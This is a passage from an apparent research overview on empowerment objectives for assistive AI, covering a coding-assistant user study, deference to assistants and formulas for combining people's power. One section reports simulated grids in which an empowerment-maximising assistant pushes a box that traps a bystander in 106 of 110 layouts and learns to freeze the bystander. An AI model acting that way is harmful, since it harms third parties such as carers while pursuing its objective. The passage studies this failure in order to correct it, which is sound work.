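Entropy sets an upper limit on empowerment, because what a person types next can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy. Predictable text therefore gives them little influence, and they lose little by letting the assistant write it. But text that is hard to predict may also give them little influence, such as a variable name that makes no difference to the program. Text can also be predictable to the model and still be wrong for the programmer.

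In the user study, 18 programmers each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same language model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

| | Empower | Ordinary model |
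|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using Empower more (78%, p = 0.015). It showed them about 9,000 characters of suggestions instead of 27,000. This reduction would matter even more to someone who reads slowly or needs the suggestions read aloud.

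The other gains are less clear. People accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the ordinary model, so Empower's higher acceptance rate came from showing fewer suggestions. Its suggestions were also about half as long. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the ordinary model.

Participants may simply have preferred shorter, less frequent suggestions. In simulations with one language model playing the programmer, a version limited to ten tokens had nearly the same acceptance rate as Empower but solved only 6.4% of the problems, compared with 17.6% for Empower. Length alone can't explain that difference, but the study with people didn't test this version.

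The simulations used a threshold of about 80%. The threshold in the user study was only one in 16, or 4 bits, so a suggestion could cover the equivalent of four balanced yes/no choices before it stopped. This suits slow typists quite well, because even a suggestion that is probably wrong can be worth the few seconds they spend reading it.

### When people want fewer options

People often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the couple's empowerment might try to stop them. The German man also gave up options when he asked his carers to always keep his head straight, because he wanted no other position.

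People may also prefer to leave decisions to the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave a higher than usual rate of thumbs-up ratings to conversations that could moderately or severely disempower them. According to the paper, these users may have been following short-term preferences they would later regret, or they may have a lasting wish to defer. For someone who needs a minute for each choice, deferring on small matters is often sensible, and an assistant that presented a list of options for every decision would exhaust them.

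*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an assistant protects a person's options more strongly when it is less certain about their preferences. This would suit a new user who answers slowly. The assistant would at first avoid doing anything hard to undo, then act more boldly as it learned what the person wanted.

Another problem is that channel capacity counts options a person could use in theory. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals the person could realistically achieve, allowing for their limited knowledge and imperfect decisions. In the version they favour, a person's power is

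log₂ Σ C²

where C is the chance of achieving each possible goal, reduced if it takes a long time. A menu of four requests that always work gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A menu of 1,000 requests that each succeed 5% of the time, because the user gets tired or the switch misfires, gives log₂ (1,000 × 0.0025) = 1.3 bits. By this measure, the short menu is better for that user. Heitzig and Potham have so far worked this out only in theory and left tests for a later paper.

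### Helping one person at another's expense

When the wheelchair user's robot moves the box, it could put it in the carer's way. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies this problem in small simulated grids containing walls, boxes, an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for picking up a key and then reaching a star. They weren't competing, since both could stand on the star at once. The user started trapped in a corner. The assistant knew neither person's goal and learned by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment.

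In one grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box along a hallway, which blocked the bystander's way out. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards but never did, because its objective didn't reward doing so. In a different grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so.

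Yang and colleagues then moved the keys and stars to make 110 versions of the hallway grid. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box far enough to block it.

These numbers don't measure how often such harm would happen in a real home. The researchers designed the grids with a narrow passage, and they say the harm depends on such a bottleneck. But homes have bottlenecks too, such as doorways and corridors, and carers have to use them. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots, as saying that patients won't use a device regularly unless it makes their carer's life much easier.

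Adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's largely solved the problem. In the 106 harmful grids, the bystander gained empowerment in 52% and had no significant change in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than when the assistant served only the user.

Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining several people's power would protect the user more than a plain sum, because it gives the most weight to whoever has the least power. Suppose the user has 1 bit of power and the carer has 6, and moving a box would give the user 1 more bit but take 2 from the carer. The plain sum would fall from 7 to 6, so an assistant that maximises it would leave the box alone. In one version of Heitzig and Potham's formula, the total would rise from 0.96 to 1.68, so the assistant would move the box. If moving it left the carer with 0 bits, the total would fall to −0.32, so the assistant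 wouldn't move it.

### A user who sends nothing

A user may stop sending commands because they are asleep, content or unable to signal. The recording may then be flat or contain electrical noise that the software misclassifies as commands. The table shows the consequences of each objective.

| Objective | Flat signal | Noise that looks like commands |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between commands and changes | Every interface scores zero | Favours interfaces that turn the noise into varied movements |
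| Effective empowerment | Nothing the assistant does raises the score | Favours situations in which the noise has large effects |
| Empowerment estimated from random moves | Keeps paths open as if the user could move | The same |
| Completing predictable text | Offers a suggestion and waits | The noise may accept suggestions at random |

The third row describes the assistant that Yang and colleagues tested. It estimates the user's empowerment as if they moved at random, so the estimate doesn't depend on what the user sends. This is useful if the user has only fallen asleep, since the path will be clear when they wake up. But if the user can no longer move, the assistant would go on clearing paths they can't use, and might block the carer to do so.

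Noise is the greater danger for the first two objectives. Suppose electrical noise makes a robot arm move in four directions equally often. The mutual information is then 2 bits per command, the same as for a user who deliberately steers in all four directions. The score would indicate good control even though nobody was controlling the arm. A regular test with known targets would detect this, and the software should stop learning and stop moving the arm whenever accuracy in that test falls to chance.

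Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could take an action automatically when the user would predictably take it anyway. This would spare a slow user many selections, but someone who couldn't signal would have no way to refuse when they wanted something else.
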